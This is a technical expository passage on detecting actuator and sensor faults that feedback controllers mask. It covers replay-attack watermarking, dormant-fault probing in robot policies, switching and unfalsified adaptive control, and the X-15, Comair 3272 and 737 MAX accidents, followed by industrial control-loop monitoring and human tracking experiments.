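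Security engineers use the same idea against attackers and call it watermarking. An attacker who has recorded a plant's normal sensor readings can replay them while damaging the plant, and a residual test may not detect the damage. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a secret random signal to the control input. Replayed readings then reflect an old signal instead of the current one. In the running example, the average product of e(t) and x(t+1) should be b·s². It falls to zero if someone replays the readings, the actuator is dead, or the sensor has frozen, so a zero average shows that something between command and reading has failed but doesn't identify the cause.

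### Changes that leave no trace

A residual test can't decide when to start probing if the faulty actuator isn't in use. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies this case for trained policies. A robot has a weakened actuator that its current task doesn't need but its next task might. The robot can make only a limited number of test movements before the next task is revealed.

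They call a change dormant under the current policy when the healthy and the changed system produce the same probability distribution over trajectories, from the moment of the change until the next task arrives. No test on passive data can detect such a change, regardless of the length of the record or the statistic used. A sufficient condition for dormancy is that the policy never reaches a combination of state and action in which the change matters, for example because it never uses the weakened actuator.

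The method sends a short pulse to one actuator and compares the response with predictions from a learned model of the healthy robot. The comparison measures how far the response has moved in the direction that a calibrated fault would move it. A coarse version of this score, sorted into five bins, updates the probability that each actuator is the faulty one. To choose a pulse, the method computes

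(current risk - expected risk after the pulse) / cost of the pulse

and takes the pulse with the highest value. Risk here is the expected loss from being wrong about the location of the fault, weighted by how much the possible future tasks need each actuator. If two actuators are equally suspect and one matters twice as much, the method tests that one first, unless its test costs more than twice as much.

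The exact size of the response also indicates how weak the actuator is. The method uses this size only when the coarse score favours a fault over health, so that noise from a healthy actuator does not produce a confident estimate of damage. After an alarm, it may run up to two more tests to refine the estimate. It then multiplies the commands to each actuator by E[G]/E[G²], the same formula as the cautious action above, where G is the uncertain strength. If G is certainly 0.35, commands are multiplied by 2.9, but if G is equally likely to be 0.35 or 1, they are multiplied by only 1.2.

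Finally, the method decides for each possible task whether to deploy the corrected policy or abstain. It predicts the score on the task, subtracts three standard deviations, and deploys only if the result is at least 0.85 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A predicted score of 0.95 passes with a standard deviation of 0.02 but fails with one of 0.05. The margin of three standard deviations is intended to keep the error rate at or below 10%. When the method abstains, it uses a fallback, which in the main experiments was the original, uncorrected policy.

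Nguyen and Huynh compared the method with seven ways of choosing test movements, including random choice, on six simulated bodies. In 80% of trials, one unused actuator had dropped to 35% of its strength. All methods had a false-alarm target of 5%.

| Simulated body | Unused actuators | Faults detected, random tests | Best of the seven alternatives | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
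| Hopper | 2 | 88% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 77% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 24% | 16.5% |

Detection is nearly perfect with one or two actuators to check and poor with sixteen. It depends just as much on how many opportunities the robot has to test them. Averaged over four of the bodies, the new method found 20% of faults with two opportunities, 48% with four and 69% with six. A robot that can spare only a couple of test movements will therefore miss most dormant faults, even with the best of these methods.

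The gains were clearest for severe faults. On four bodies with an actuator at 20% strength, the method's deployed policies averaged 0.85, against 0.69 for the best alternative. The advantage mostly disappeared for mild faults because the response to a pulse was no larger than the noise. In an experiment on unfamiliar fault severities, the method corrected faulty actuators better in most settings, but its overall regret (the gap to the best achievable score, with healthy trials included) was higher than the best alternative's at every severity tested.

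The deploy-or-abstain rule missed its 10% target for how often scores could fall below the guaranteed minimum. The rate was 15.4% in the main comparison and 26.7% on two-legged walkers with fault severities absent from calibration. The alternatives in the main comparison did worse, at 17% to 21%. The guarantee depends on the model and the calibration data being correct, and Nguyen and Huynh don't present it as a formal safety guarantee.

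The experiments also make the problem easier than it would be on a real machine. At most one actuator changes, everything runs in simulation, and every test movement starts from a saved state that the simulator can restore. A warehouse robot has to test a suspect joint from whatever position it is in. The method also assumes that the response changes in proportion to the fault. Its severity estimates became biased for a simulated battery pack, whose response saturates.

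### Trying another controller

Switching methods test a correction by replacing it. An early example is the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet whose deviation sent current to the other units. When a magnet moved too far, a stepping switch gave its unit new, randomly chosen connection strengths, and the switching continued until all four magnets stayed within their limits. Each switch had 25 positions, which allowed 390,625 combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the machine kept switching until it was stable again.

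The homeostat needed only a limit on the deviation, without a model or a diagnosis. In the running example, a controller could reverse the sign of k whenever |x| exceeds 10. If the actuator reverses while x is 1, |x| passes the limit after six steps, and the new sign restores the factor of 0.5. But if the actuator's effect were only halved, the controller would almost never switch, because masking keeps x small.

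In *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, Wang, Paul and colleagues describe Mårtensson's proof that trying candidate controllers in a fixed order will succeed as long as at least one of them can work. They call such schemes impractical because the plant may behave badly for a long time before the right candidate is tried.

Multiple-model supervision chooses controllers more selectively. The supervisor runs a bank of models, for example with b = 1, 0.5 and -1, and connects the controller designed for whichever model currently predicts best. Switching is fast when the true plant resembles one of the models. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon point out in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control* that if none is close, the controller chosen this way may destabilise the plant.

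A fallback rule can switch controllers without identifying the plant. In *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (2022), the loop normally runs on an unverified controller, which might be learned. When its command differs from a trusted controller's by more than a threshold, the trusted controller takes over for a fixed number of steps. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022) proves that the long-run cost then stays bounded however bad the unverified controller is. However, the proof requires the trusted controller to stabilise the plant as it is now, so a reversed actuator could make both controllers fail.

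### Unfalsified control

Safonov and Tsao (1997), in *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, proposed judging candidate controllers against recorded data, without a plant model. The method discards a candidate once the data contradict its performance requirement, even if the candidate has never controlled the plant.

This works because many controllers can be run backwards. Write the control law as u = k·(r - x), where r is the goal. For any recorded x and u, a candidate with gain k would have issued the same command if the goal had been x + u/k. This is its fictitious reference. The method then checks whether the record would count as good performance for that goal. A common cost, which Dehghani and colleagues examine, is the largest value so far of

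(Σu² + Σ(fictitious reference - x)²) / (Σ(fictitious reference)² + α)

where the sums run over the record and α is a constant.

Suppose the running example has two candidate controllers, k = 0.5 and k = -0.5, with no noise, α = 1, a goal of 0 and a starting deviation of 1. The controller k = 0.5 is in use when the actuator reverses, and its first command is -0.5. For k = 0.5 the fictitious reference is 0 and the cost is 1.25, while for k = -0.5 the reference is 2 and the cost is 0.25. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues switches to the candidate with the lowest cost whenever the current controller's cost exceeds it by a set margin, say 0.1, so it switches at once. The deviation rises to 1.5 and then halves at every step, and the new controller's cost levels off at 1.

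If the actuator is healthy, the first command and both costs are the same, so the algorithm also switches, this time to the wrong controller. The deviation then grows to 2.5 over the next four steps, until the cost of k = -0.5 passes 1.35 and the algorithm returns to k = 0.5 for good. The low initial cost of the untried controller meant only that no data had yet contradicted it. (With constant noise and a goal fixed at 0, the cost of the right controller would keep rising too. Wang and colleagues also leave noise out when they present their algorithm.)

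Returning to the right controller depends on a property that Safonov's group calls cost-detectability. *Safe Adaptive Switching Control* (Stefanovic and Safonov, 2008) uses the term for cost functions that detect evidence of instability. Wang and colleagues define it for a cost function together with a set of controllers. Under their definition, the final controller's cost must stay bounded if and only if the recorded data are consistent with a stable loop, for any plant and any sequence of switches that eventually stops. Without this property, a controller can destabilise the plant while its cost stays low, so a failing correction can go unnoticed. The cost need not depend on the plant model, so a wrong model can't hide the failure.

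Wang and colleagues prove that a suitable cost function has this property when every candidate controller can be run backwards stably. If at least one candidate can stabilise the plant, their algorithm then switches only finitely many times, and the loop is stable. Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov extend the approach from a finite list of controllers to a continuous range in *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*.

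Dehghani and colleagues show that an algorithm that switches only finitely many times can still connect a controller that fails to stabilise the plant. Their example has an unstable plant and two candidate controllers, only one of which stabilises it. The algorithm started with the stabilising controller and could switch every 5 seconds. It switched to the other controller for 5 seconds before changing back. With a starting deviation of 10, the wrong controller stayed connected for 20 seconds and the control signal exceeded 7,000. No single limit on this time holds for all starting conditions. They also warn that the loop can become unstable without any sign of this in the value of the particular cost function used.

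The method can be slow to detect a new failure in a controller that has worked for months. The cost function sums over the whole record, so if the goal has often been far from zero, the denominator is large and a new failure must do considerable damage before the ratio rises. Discounting old data would shorten this delay and let a candidate recover from an old falsification, which is useful after a repair.

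### When the direction of the correction is unknown

Adaptive controllers that adjust a gain continuously usually assume that the sign of b is known. A continuous-time version of the running example, dx/dt = x + b·u with u = -k·x, shows why. Here k grows at the rate x², starting from k = 0 and x = 1. If b = 1, x peaks at about 1.4 and then decays to zero, while k settles at about 2.4. If b = -1, the control pushes x further from zero. A larger x makes k grow faster, which strengthens the push, and x becomes infinite after one unit of time.

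Textbook stability proofs make further assumptions, such as a limit on the order of the plant. Stefanovic, Wang and Safonov looked for stability conditions that need no assumptions about the plant, and this work led to the switching algorithms above.

In 1983 Roger Nussbaum showed that continuous adaptation can also work without knowing the sign. He replaced k in the control law with a function that swings between ever larger positive and negative values, such as k²·cos(k). As k grows, the controller pushes in one direction, then harder in the other, until a push in the right direction is strong enough to bring x to zero.

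The drawback is a rough transient. By our calculation for this example, the deviation peaks at about 7.1 when b = 1, five times as high as with a known sign, and at about 2.3 when b = -1. Later reversals are worse because k never decreases. If the actuator reverses after the loop has settled with b = 1, and a gust then sets x to 1 again, the deviation peaks at about 10.5. After a second reversal, it peaks at about 16. Constant noise would keep k growing and restart the swings even without a fault. The Nussbaum gain compensates for a reversal without detecting it, although a monitor that read k would have a record of the search.

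Knowing the sign of b is not enough if that sign holds only for slow signals. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed this in the early 1980s with an influential counterexample. They simulated standard adaptive controllers, which had stability proofs for a first-order plant, on a plant that also had a fast, well-damped response the design had left out. At 16.1 radians per second, this extra response delayed the output by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency pushed the wrong way. A small sinusoidal disturbance produced an error that adaptation could not remove. The controller kept raising its gains in response, and after a period of apparently good control the loop became unstable.

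Engineers responded by changing the adaptation rule. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small, and leakage pulls the gains back towards safe values. Both limit the drift, but a dead zone also keeps the controller from adapting to the small errors that a masked fault produces. Karl Johan Åström, who analysed the counterexample in 1983, stressed the role of excitation. If the reference signal varied enough at the frequencies where the simple model was accurate, the data would constrain the gains and the disturbance would move them less.

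## Records from aircraft and industrial plants

Between December 1961 and November 1967, an adaptive controller called the MH-96 flew 65 times on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft flown by NASA and the US Air Force. The pilot died on the last of these flights. The MH-96 continuously tested its own corrective action by raising its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly. Its flight record is evidence of how well this method worked outside a laboratory.

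### How the MH-96 set its gain

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. With the MH-96 it climbed as high as 354,200 feet (108 kilometres), where there is almost no air for its tail surfaces to push against. The tail surfaces therefore lost nearly all their effect on the way up and regained it quickly on the way down, within a flight of about twelve minutes.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller adjusted its own gain. The controller compared the rotation rate the pilot had asked for with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. The gain rose until the loop was on the verge of instability, a level engineers call the critical gain, where a small, steady oscillation appears at a known frequency. A filter isolated this oscillation, and a circuit compared its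 size with a preset level. The gain went up if the oscillation was too small and came down if it was too large.

The running example has the same threshold. With a = 1, oscillations in the loop stop dying away when b·k reaches 2, so this kind of controller would hold k just below 2/b. If b halves, the oscillation fades and the controller doubles k. The gain therefore provides a running estimate of control effectiveness, even though the controller contains no model of the aircraft. The loop's own oscillation also tests the actuator, so a weakness there can't stay hidden while the oscillation continues.

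The designers used this estimate to decide when to switch on the small rocket thrusters that steered the X-15 above the atmosphere. According to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, the MH-96 automatically armed the thrusters when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. A high gain meant that the tail surfaces had stopped working, so the controller was detecting the problem as well as compensating for it.

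But the estimate depended on measuring the oscillation accurately. Turbulence, vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some energy at the filter's frequency. The circuit treated that energy as oscillation and lowered the gain, even when the loop was far from instability. Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then rose past the critical value.

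Slack in the mechanical linkage caused a further delay. During re-entry, the control surfaces became effective again while the gain was still at its maximum, but the slack absorbed small movements, so no oscillation formed. The gain came down only after a disturbance large enough to take up the slack. Engineers had seen this problem on the ground simulator and made the gain drop faster once shaking began, which kept most episodes too small for the pilot to notice.

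### What pilots noticed

On most flights the gain was away from its critical value most of the time, and pilots usually could not tell. They rated the aircraft about as highly as the two other X-15s, which had fixed-gain systems, and rated it higher for re-entry and flight outside the atmosphere. In a simulator study, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable despite changes in stability that made it impossible to control without assistance.

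The pilots were less comfortable with losing familiar cues. Lowering the landing gear normally pitches an aircraft slightly, so the pilot can feel that the lever has worked. The X-15's controller cancelled that movement. It also held the nose steady as the airspeed fell, with no change in the feel of the stick. Thompson and Welsh report that such an aircraft feels solid until it goes out of control. They attribute this to rate command, in which the stick sets a rate of rotation, rather than to the adaptive gain. A fixed-gain controller with rate command would have hidden the same cues.

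Component failures were just as hard to notice. Each axis had two electronic channels, and if one failed, the gain in the other rose to compensate. Over the 65 flights, NASA counted two persistent failures that affected performance, one of which the pilot detected as a slight pull to one side. Eight other electronic components failed without affecting performance, and only maintenance technicians found them. NASA credits the spare channels and fail-safe monitors as well as the adaptive gain, so the count doesn't show how many of the eight failures the gain alone would have hidden. The compensation was useful, but after such a failure the aircraft had less redundancy than its pilot had reason to believe.

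### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was to fly to 250,000 feet with several experiments on board. One used a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod. The motor was an off-the-shelf part. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* (2015) explains that the designers did not have its original specifications and did not know that it generated high voltages. In thin air, the motor began to arc and sent electrical noise into the aircraft's systems.

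Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the timing in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The table converts their clock times to seconds after release.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 60 | Arcing begins at about 90,000 feet, and all data sent to the ground become noisy |
| 81 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 93 to 113 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks too far, and the nose starts to drift right |
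| 139 | The pitch and roll dampers disengage |
| 164 | Ground control puts the peak altitude at about 261,000 feet |
| 178 | He takes direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick |
| 212 | He describes the controls as "squirrelly" |
| 226 | The arcing ends |
| 234 | He reports a spin |
| 263 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 270 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at their maximum speed |
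| 287 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The noise repeatedly drove the gain below its critical value. Near the top of the flight, this disarmed the thrusters. Such low gain would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. As Thompson and Welsh point out, Adams had no indicator showing the disarming, and the loss was easy to miss. When the thrusters first disarmed, the tail surfaces still had some effect. Later, the thrusters happened to have just rearmed each time he was due to carry out a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded to his inputs.

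Adams eventually realised that something was wrong and switched to the manual thruster stick. He apparently mistook which of two display modes an instrument was in, so his corrections turned the aircraft further from its flight path until it was flying sideways and began to spin. The thrusters were working by this time, but because he read the error in reverse, the effect on the heading was the same as if the controls had reversed.

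A circuit designed to detect a failed yaw gyroscope made matters worse during the spin. It registered a failure whenever the measured rotation exceeded 20 degrees per second. The spin was faster than that, so the circuit disconnected a healthy gyroscope and with it the yaw damping. Adams received no indication of this either. The rule was reasonable for the flights its designers had in mind, but a spin is one of the few situations in which an aircraft really does rotate that fast.

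Large commands and fast rotation also masked the small oscillation that would normally have reduced the gain, so all the gains reached their maximum. As the aircraft fell out of the spin into thicker air, the tail surfaces quickly became effective again, and the pitch loop became unstable. The surfaces moved through 20 degrees at their limit of 26 degrees per second. Because pitch and roll used the same surfaces, Adams lost control of both. He could have reduced the gain by hand, but had no indication that it was too high.

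People on the ground had better evidence. Barshi and colleagues list the noisy data, a mismatch between the transmitted altitude and the radar, the pilot's reports of warning lights, and the disengaged dampers. During the wing rocking, a ground controller also noticed unusually large movements of the pitch and roll servos, the effort signal that reveals masking, and reported a control problem. This information did not lead to a response, and 20 seconds after Adams switched to the manual stick, the flight controller was still telling him that he was in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues conclude that an early decision to abort would very likely have saved the flight.

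### Two readings of the accident

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give a different account of the initial fault. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, and modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of control effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spin, and its adaptive gain went into a sustained oscillation. In their reading, the actuator changed suddenly, the aircraft no longer matched the model used in the design, and the adaptive gain was not flexible enough to recover.

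The simulation shows that such a fault could have caused a similar accident, but the 80% loss is an assumption. Dydek and colleagues state that flight recordings were not available and work from a radio transcript, but Thompson and Welsh had published recorded traces of the gain, the tail servo and the aircraft's attitude. Those traces are evidence against a weakened surface as the initial fault, because a less effective surface should produce less oscillation and therefore a higher gain. The recorded gain kept falling, as it would if noise had entered the measurement. The simulated aircraft also did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking, and it never recovered from its spin. Dydek and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference in spin recovery to the pilot's use of techniques that the simulation lacked.

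The later NASA-linked work treats the electrical fault as having damaged the information that both the controller and the pilot relied on. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) trace the loss of control to failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. According to Barshi and colleagues, arcing started the accident, and the adaptive controller induced the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft. They add that Adams apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

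Saturation links the two stages in this account. Orr and VanZwieten explain in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that large pilot commands saturated the analogue electronics, which stopped the gain from adapting. Dydek and colleagues propose a replacement controller that accounts for saturation, but their equations limit how far a surface can move, whereas in 1967 the surfaces had reached a limit on how fast they could move. Their claim that a modern controller would have completed all 200 or so X-15 flights safely therefore goes well beyond the evidence. They tested the replacement against a weakened surface, and it's not clear that it would have coped with disarmed thrusters, a misread instrument or noise in its own measurements. Their later journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and presents the analysis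 as a set of "how and what if" scenarios.

The NASA-linked account fits the recordings better, but its technical lead, Orr, was not a disinterested outsider. *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft* also describes Orr as a flight-control specialist for the Space Launch System, NASA's large rocket, whose controller borrows from the MH-96. Thompson and Welsh, writing only a few years after the accident, neither put the whole blame on the adaptive gain nor absolved it. The mechanical arrangement, the shared tail surfaces and the pilot's situation all contributed, but an adaptive system was supposed to keep working despite such practical compromises. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the first and only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. A single accident on an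 experimental aircraft does not give an accident rate for adaptive control.

### A rocket controller that lowers its own gain

The MH-96 was designed to operate at the edge of instability. Orr and VanZwieten's controller for launch vehicles also watches for oscillation but normally stays well away from that edge. A conventional autopilot steers the rocket by tilting its engine nozzles, and an adaptive law multiplies the autopilot's command by a total gain kT. This gain is 1 when the adaptive law has nothing to correct and can range from 0.5 to 2.

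It is the sum of a fixed part, 0.5, and an adaptive part ka, which changes at the rate

(1 - ka/1.5)·A·e² - D·ka·s - L·(kT - 1)

The first term raises the gain when the rocket's motion differs from what a reference model predicts, and e measures the difference. This term shrinks to zero as ka approaches 1.5. The last term, called leakage, pulls the total gain back towards 1. With the paper's value of L = 0.05 per second, it removes about two-thirds of any departure from 1 in 20 seconds.

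The middle term lowers the gain when corrections excite oscillation. The controller filters the slow part, which is ordinary steering, out of its own nozzle command, then squares and smooths what remains to obtain s. If the rocket's body starts to bend in time with the steering, the command develops a fast component, s grows, and the gain falls, so the corrections put less energy into the bending. With the paper's settings, and assuming angles in radians, a steady oscillation of only about 0.16 degrees in the command would lower the total gain to about 0.6.

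Orr and VanZwieten tested the controller in ten simulated cases. In one, the rocket's first bending mode was 30% slower than expected and appeared twice as strongly in the sensor. The conventional autopilot drove the bending to probable structural failure. The adaptive law, switched on ten seconds after lift-off, immediately reduced the gain almost to its minimum and kept the rocket stable. In another case, the aerodynamic forces tending to tip the rocket over were three times their expected size, and a strong wind shear hit it near the point of greatest air pressure. The adaptive law raised the gain to about 1.5 and again prevented the loss of the rocket. Four of the ten cases would have destroyed the rocket without adaptation. In the other six, the adaptive law did very little or helped modestly.

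The designers chose these cases, which cover motion in a single plane. In late 2013 NASA also flew the algorithm on a modified F/A-18 fighter, which followed trajectories resembling part of a rocket's ascent. The aircraft's software simulated bending and other rocket dynamics, and the tests exercised both the increase in gain and the reduction of gain in response to oscillation. These flights went beyond pure simulation, but the engineers knew which problem they had introduced, so the tests measure compensation better than detection.

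The total gain, kT, would be useful to a monitor because a high value suggests poor tracking and a low one suggests oscillation. The adaptive law itself raises no alarm, though. A total gain of 2 can offset a halved control effectiveness, but if a nozzle stopped responding completely, the gain would only climb towards its limit. VanZwieten (2017) describes separate logic in the Space Launch System's controller that redistributes steering commands among the engines when one fails, so compensation for a lost engine doesn't depend on the adaptive gain responding correctly.

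A neural-network controller that NASA tested on a modified F-15 was less successful at compensation. In flights during the 2000s, engineers used software to freeze one of the aircraft's horizontal tail surfaces, and test pilots flew in formation with and without adaptation. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported the results in 2007. With the network adapting, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft developed a tendency to roll back and forth as the pilot tried to correct it. The network adjusted the controls from tracking errors, without needing to identify the frozen surface. A single tracking score would have hidden the new roll problem behind the improvement in pitch.

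### Autopilots that concealed or repeated a correction

The same problems occur in ordinary airliners, which don't have adaptive gains. Comair Flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer 120, was approaching Detroit on 9 January 1997 when a thin, rough layer of ice built up on its wings. The autopilot was holding a left turn. As the ice reduced the wings' lift unevenly, the autopilot applied more and more right control to keep the bank from steepening, but it steepened anyway. At about 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected automatically, and the aircraft rolled past vertical within seconds. All 29 people on board died.

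The National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the increasing force needed on the control wheel and changed what they were doing. The autopilot was commanding right in a left turn while the bank kept increasing, which showed that its correction was losing its effect. The pilots could have seen the wheel move, but no alarm drew their attention to it. The Board recommended a warning that would sound when an aircraft exceeds the bank or pitch that its autopilot is allowed to command. This warning would come later than one based on the autopilot's effort, but it would be simpler to add and less likely to sound in ordinary turbulence.

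Masking was only one cause of the accident. The Board put the main blame on inadequate standards and procedures for icing certification, and on the regulator's failure to require safe minimum speeds. A higher speed would have left the wings with more lift in reserve, whether or not anyone noticed the ice.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too large. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, MCAS used only the left sensor for this angle, which read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up, and after five seconds MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

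MCAS's corrections still had their full effect on the aircraft, but they could not remove a constant sensor error, so the condition for acting remained true after each one. A residual test on changes in the reading might have missed the fault too, because a fixed offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next. The clearest unused signal was the other sensor, on the right side of the nose. The captain's repeated opposite trim was also evidence of a fault, since a pilot who cancels the same correction 20 times is unlikely to need it. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors, disables MCAS if they disagree too much, and allows only one activation each time the angle of attack becomes high.

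The previous evening, another crew had dealt with the same fault on the same aircraft by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, and had flown on to Jakarta. The maintenance record omitted that step, so the next crew could not use it, although accident investigators could later reconstruct it. Recognising a harmful correction helps only if there is still a practical way to stop or reverse it. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also switched off the motor in March 2019, but they could not move the stabiliser by hand at high speed. After they restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

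### Measuring control loops in industry

A refinery or paper mill has hundreds or thousands of feedback loops, too many for people to watch. In 1989 Thomas Harris proposed a measure of loop performance that needs only a loop's routine readings and an estimate of its delay. The Harris index, in the form used here, is the actual variance of the controlled quantity divided by the smallest variance that any feedback controller could achieve, so the best possible value is 1.

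Delay sets that minimum, because no controller can cancel a disturbance before its action takes effect. In the running example, an action affects the next reading, so only one step's noise is unavoidable and the minimum variance is 1. If each action took three steps to take effect, three steps' noise would accumulate first and the minimum would be 3. In practice, an engineer can estimate the minimum without experimenting on the plant, by fitting a statistical model that predicts future readings from past ones. The variance of the model's prediction error over the length of the delay is the estimate.

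| Running example with u = -0.5x, unless stated | Variance of readings | Minimum variance | Harris index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Control effectiveness halved | 2.29 | 1 | 2.29 |
| More noise, actuator healthy | 2.29 | 1.71 | 1.33 |
| Sensor shows half the deviation | 0.57 | 0.25 | 2.29 |
| Actuator healthy, k set to 0.25 | 2.29 | 1 | 2.29 |

The index distinguishes a weaker correction from a noisier environment, which the variance alone could not do. It also detects a faulty sensor whose readings look unusually steady. But a badly tuned controller gets the same score as a broken actuator, so the index helps choose which loops to inspect, and an engineer still has to diagnose each one. It is also slow, because telling a loop factor of 0.5 from 0.75 with reasonable confidence takes a few hundred readings. With 100 readings, the estimated factor has a standard error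 of about 0.07 to 0.09.

Sticking valves are a common reason for a poor score. Friction holds the valve still, so the correction has no effect while the controller's integral term keeps increasing the command. When the force becomes large enough, the valve jumps, often too far, and the same process starts in the other direction. On a flow loop, the command typically forms a triangular wave, while the flow looks more like a square wave. Retuning the controller may slow this cycle without stopping it.

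Several detection methods look for that pattern. Alexander Horch's method, from the late 1990s, compares the command with the reading at different time shifts. In many flow loops, a sticking valve puts them about a quarter of a cycle apart, while an outside oscillation or an overly strong controller produces a different offset. The method doesn't work for every plant, and it has known difficulty with tank levels. Other methods plot the reading against the command and look for a closed curve instead of a line, or use statistics that respond to how abruptly the valve jumps.

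Technicians can also test the valve directly. If the oscillation stops when they switch the controller to manual, the cause is probably inside the loop, and if it continues, the cause is probably elsewhere in the plant. They can then change the command in small steps and record when the valve moves. This kind of probing provides more direct evidence than a pattern in past data, but it disturbs production.

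In the early 2000s, Lane Desborough and Randy Miller of Honeywell published the best-known survey of control-loop performance. They combined a minimum-variance measure with a test for oscillation and adjusted the ratings to practical expectations for each type of loop. Of about 26,000 controllers, 16% were excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The remaining 36% (more than 9,000) were effectively running in open loop because people had put them in manual or their output was saturated for much of the time.

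Only about a third of the loops therefore performed acceptably. The other two-thirds did not necessarily have a failed correction, because the fair and poor groups include loops with bad tuning as well as faulty equipment. An operator may have switched a controller to manual after noticing that it was making things worse, which would count as successful detection, or the controller may have been in manual since the plant started up. William Bialkowski examined causes more closely in his audits of Canadian paper mills in the early 1990s, and attributed poor performance in about 30% of loops to valves. Paper mills are a narrow sample, however, and neither figure shows how long any fault had gone unnoticed.

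In 2016, Margret Bauer and colleagues surveyed industrial practitioners about their use of performance monitoring. The survey did not measure individual loops, so it can't update Honeywell's percentages, which are more than two decades old and may not reflect the condition of plants today.

### Failures that never became accidents

Investigators write accident reports about aircraft that crash, so the reports cover cases in which the controller could no longer compensate. If an autopilot corrects for a little ice and the ice melts during the descent, no report follows. The number of flights on which masking occurs is therefore unknown, and nobody can calculate how often masking leads to an accident. Surveys of industrial control loops do include thousands of uneventful cases, but a loop that compensates well receives a good rating whether its valve is sound or half worn out.

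The X-15's maintenance record is unusual because technicians inspected the controller regardless of how the flight had gone. They counted ten electronic failures. The pilot noticed one, and eight did not affect performance in flight. This is a small sample from one heavily maintained aircraft, but it includes the harmless cases missing from accident reports. To estimate how often compensation hides faults in other systems, operators would need to schedule inspections independently of performance and log actuator effort alongside the error.

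## Experiments with human operators when the controls change

Accident and maintenance records rarely show when an operator first noticed a fault. In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose when the controls change, repeat the change dozens of times, and ask the operator to press a button when they notice it.

### The tracking task

In most of these experiments, a person moves a stick to keep a marker on a target, and partway through the run the experimenter changes how the marker responds without warning. A compensatory display shows only the error, as a gap between the marker and a fixed point. A pursuit display shows the marker and a moving target separately, so the person can also see what each stick movement does to the marker. The target usually follows a sum of sine waves too irregular to anticipate.

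The experimenter can change the gain (the size of b in the running example), reverse its sign, or change the dynamics. With a single integrator, the stick position sets the marker's speed, much as each action in the running example shifts x by a fixed amount per step. With a double integrator, the stick position sets the marker's acceleration, so the marker keeps moving after the stick returns to centre and the person has to push the other way to stop it.

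In *Adaptive Manual Control*, Van Ham (2021) reviews the early experiments, beginning with one Young and colleagues published in 1964. They reported results for two people, who had practised with eight settings in which the marker moved 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as far as the stick, in the same or the opposite direction. Because the target's movement also adds to the error, the team averaged many recordings of each type of change, then subtracted the average of recordings made when the controls did not change.

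| Change | Average effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Sign reversed | Rose sharply for about 0.5 seconds, then fell just as fast |
| Gain raised | Jumped at once; correction within 0.3 seconds, normal after 1 to 2 seconds |
| Gain lowered | Grew slowly; the person adapted within 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sign reversed and gain raised | Reached the highest peak |
| Sign reversed and gain lowered | Built up slowly and took a long time to settle |

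When the sign and the gain changed together, people corrected the sign first. Young and colleagues proposed that people adapt in three stages: they detect the change, identify the new dynamics, and modify their own control to suit them. They measured recovery and found that two practised people could compensate for a reversal very quickly, but they only inferred the separate detection stage.

### Measuring the moment of detection

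Miller and Elkind (1967), in *The Adaptive Response of the Human Controller to Sudden Changes*, modelled how a trained operator detects a change in the controls. In their model, the operator expects each stick movement to change the error's rate by a certain amount. The operator detects a change when the residual, the difference between the observed and expected amounts, exceeds a set multiple of its usual standard deviation. Engineers use the same kind of residual test, but here the expected values come from the operator's mental model of the plant.

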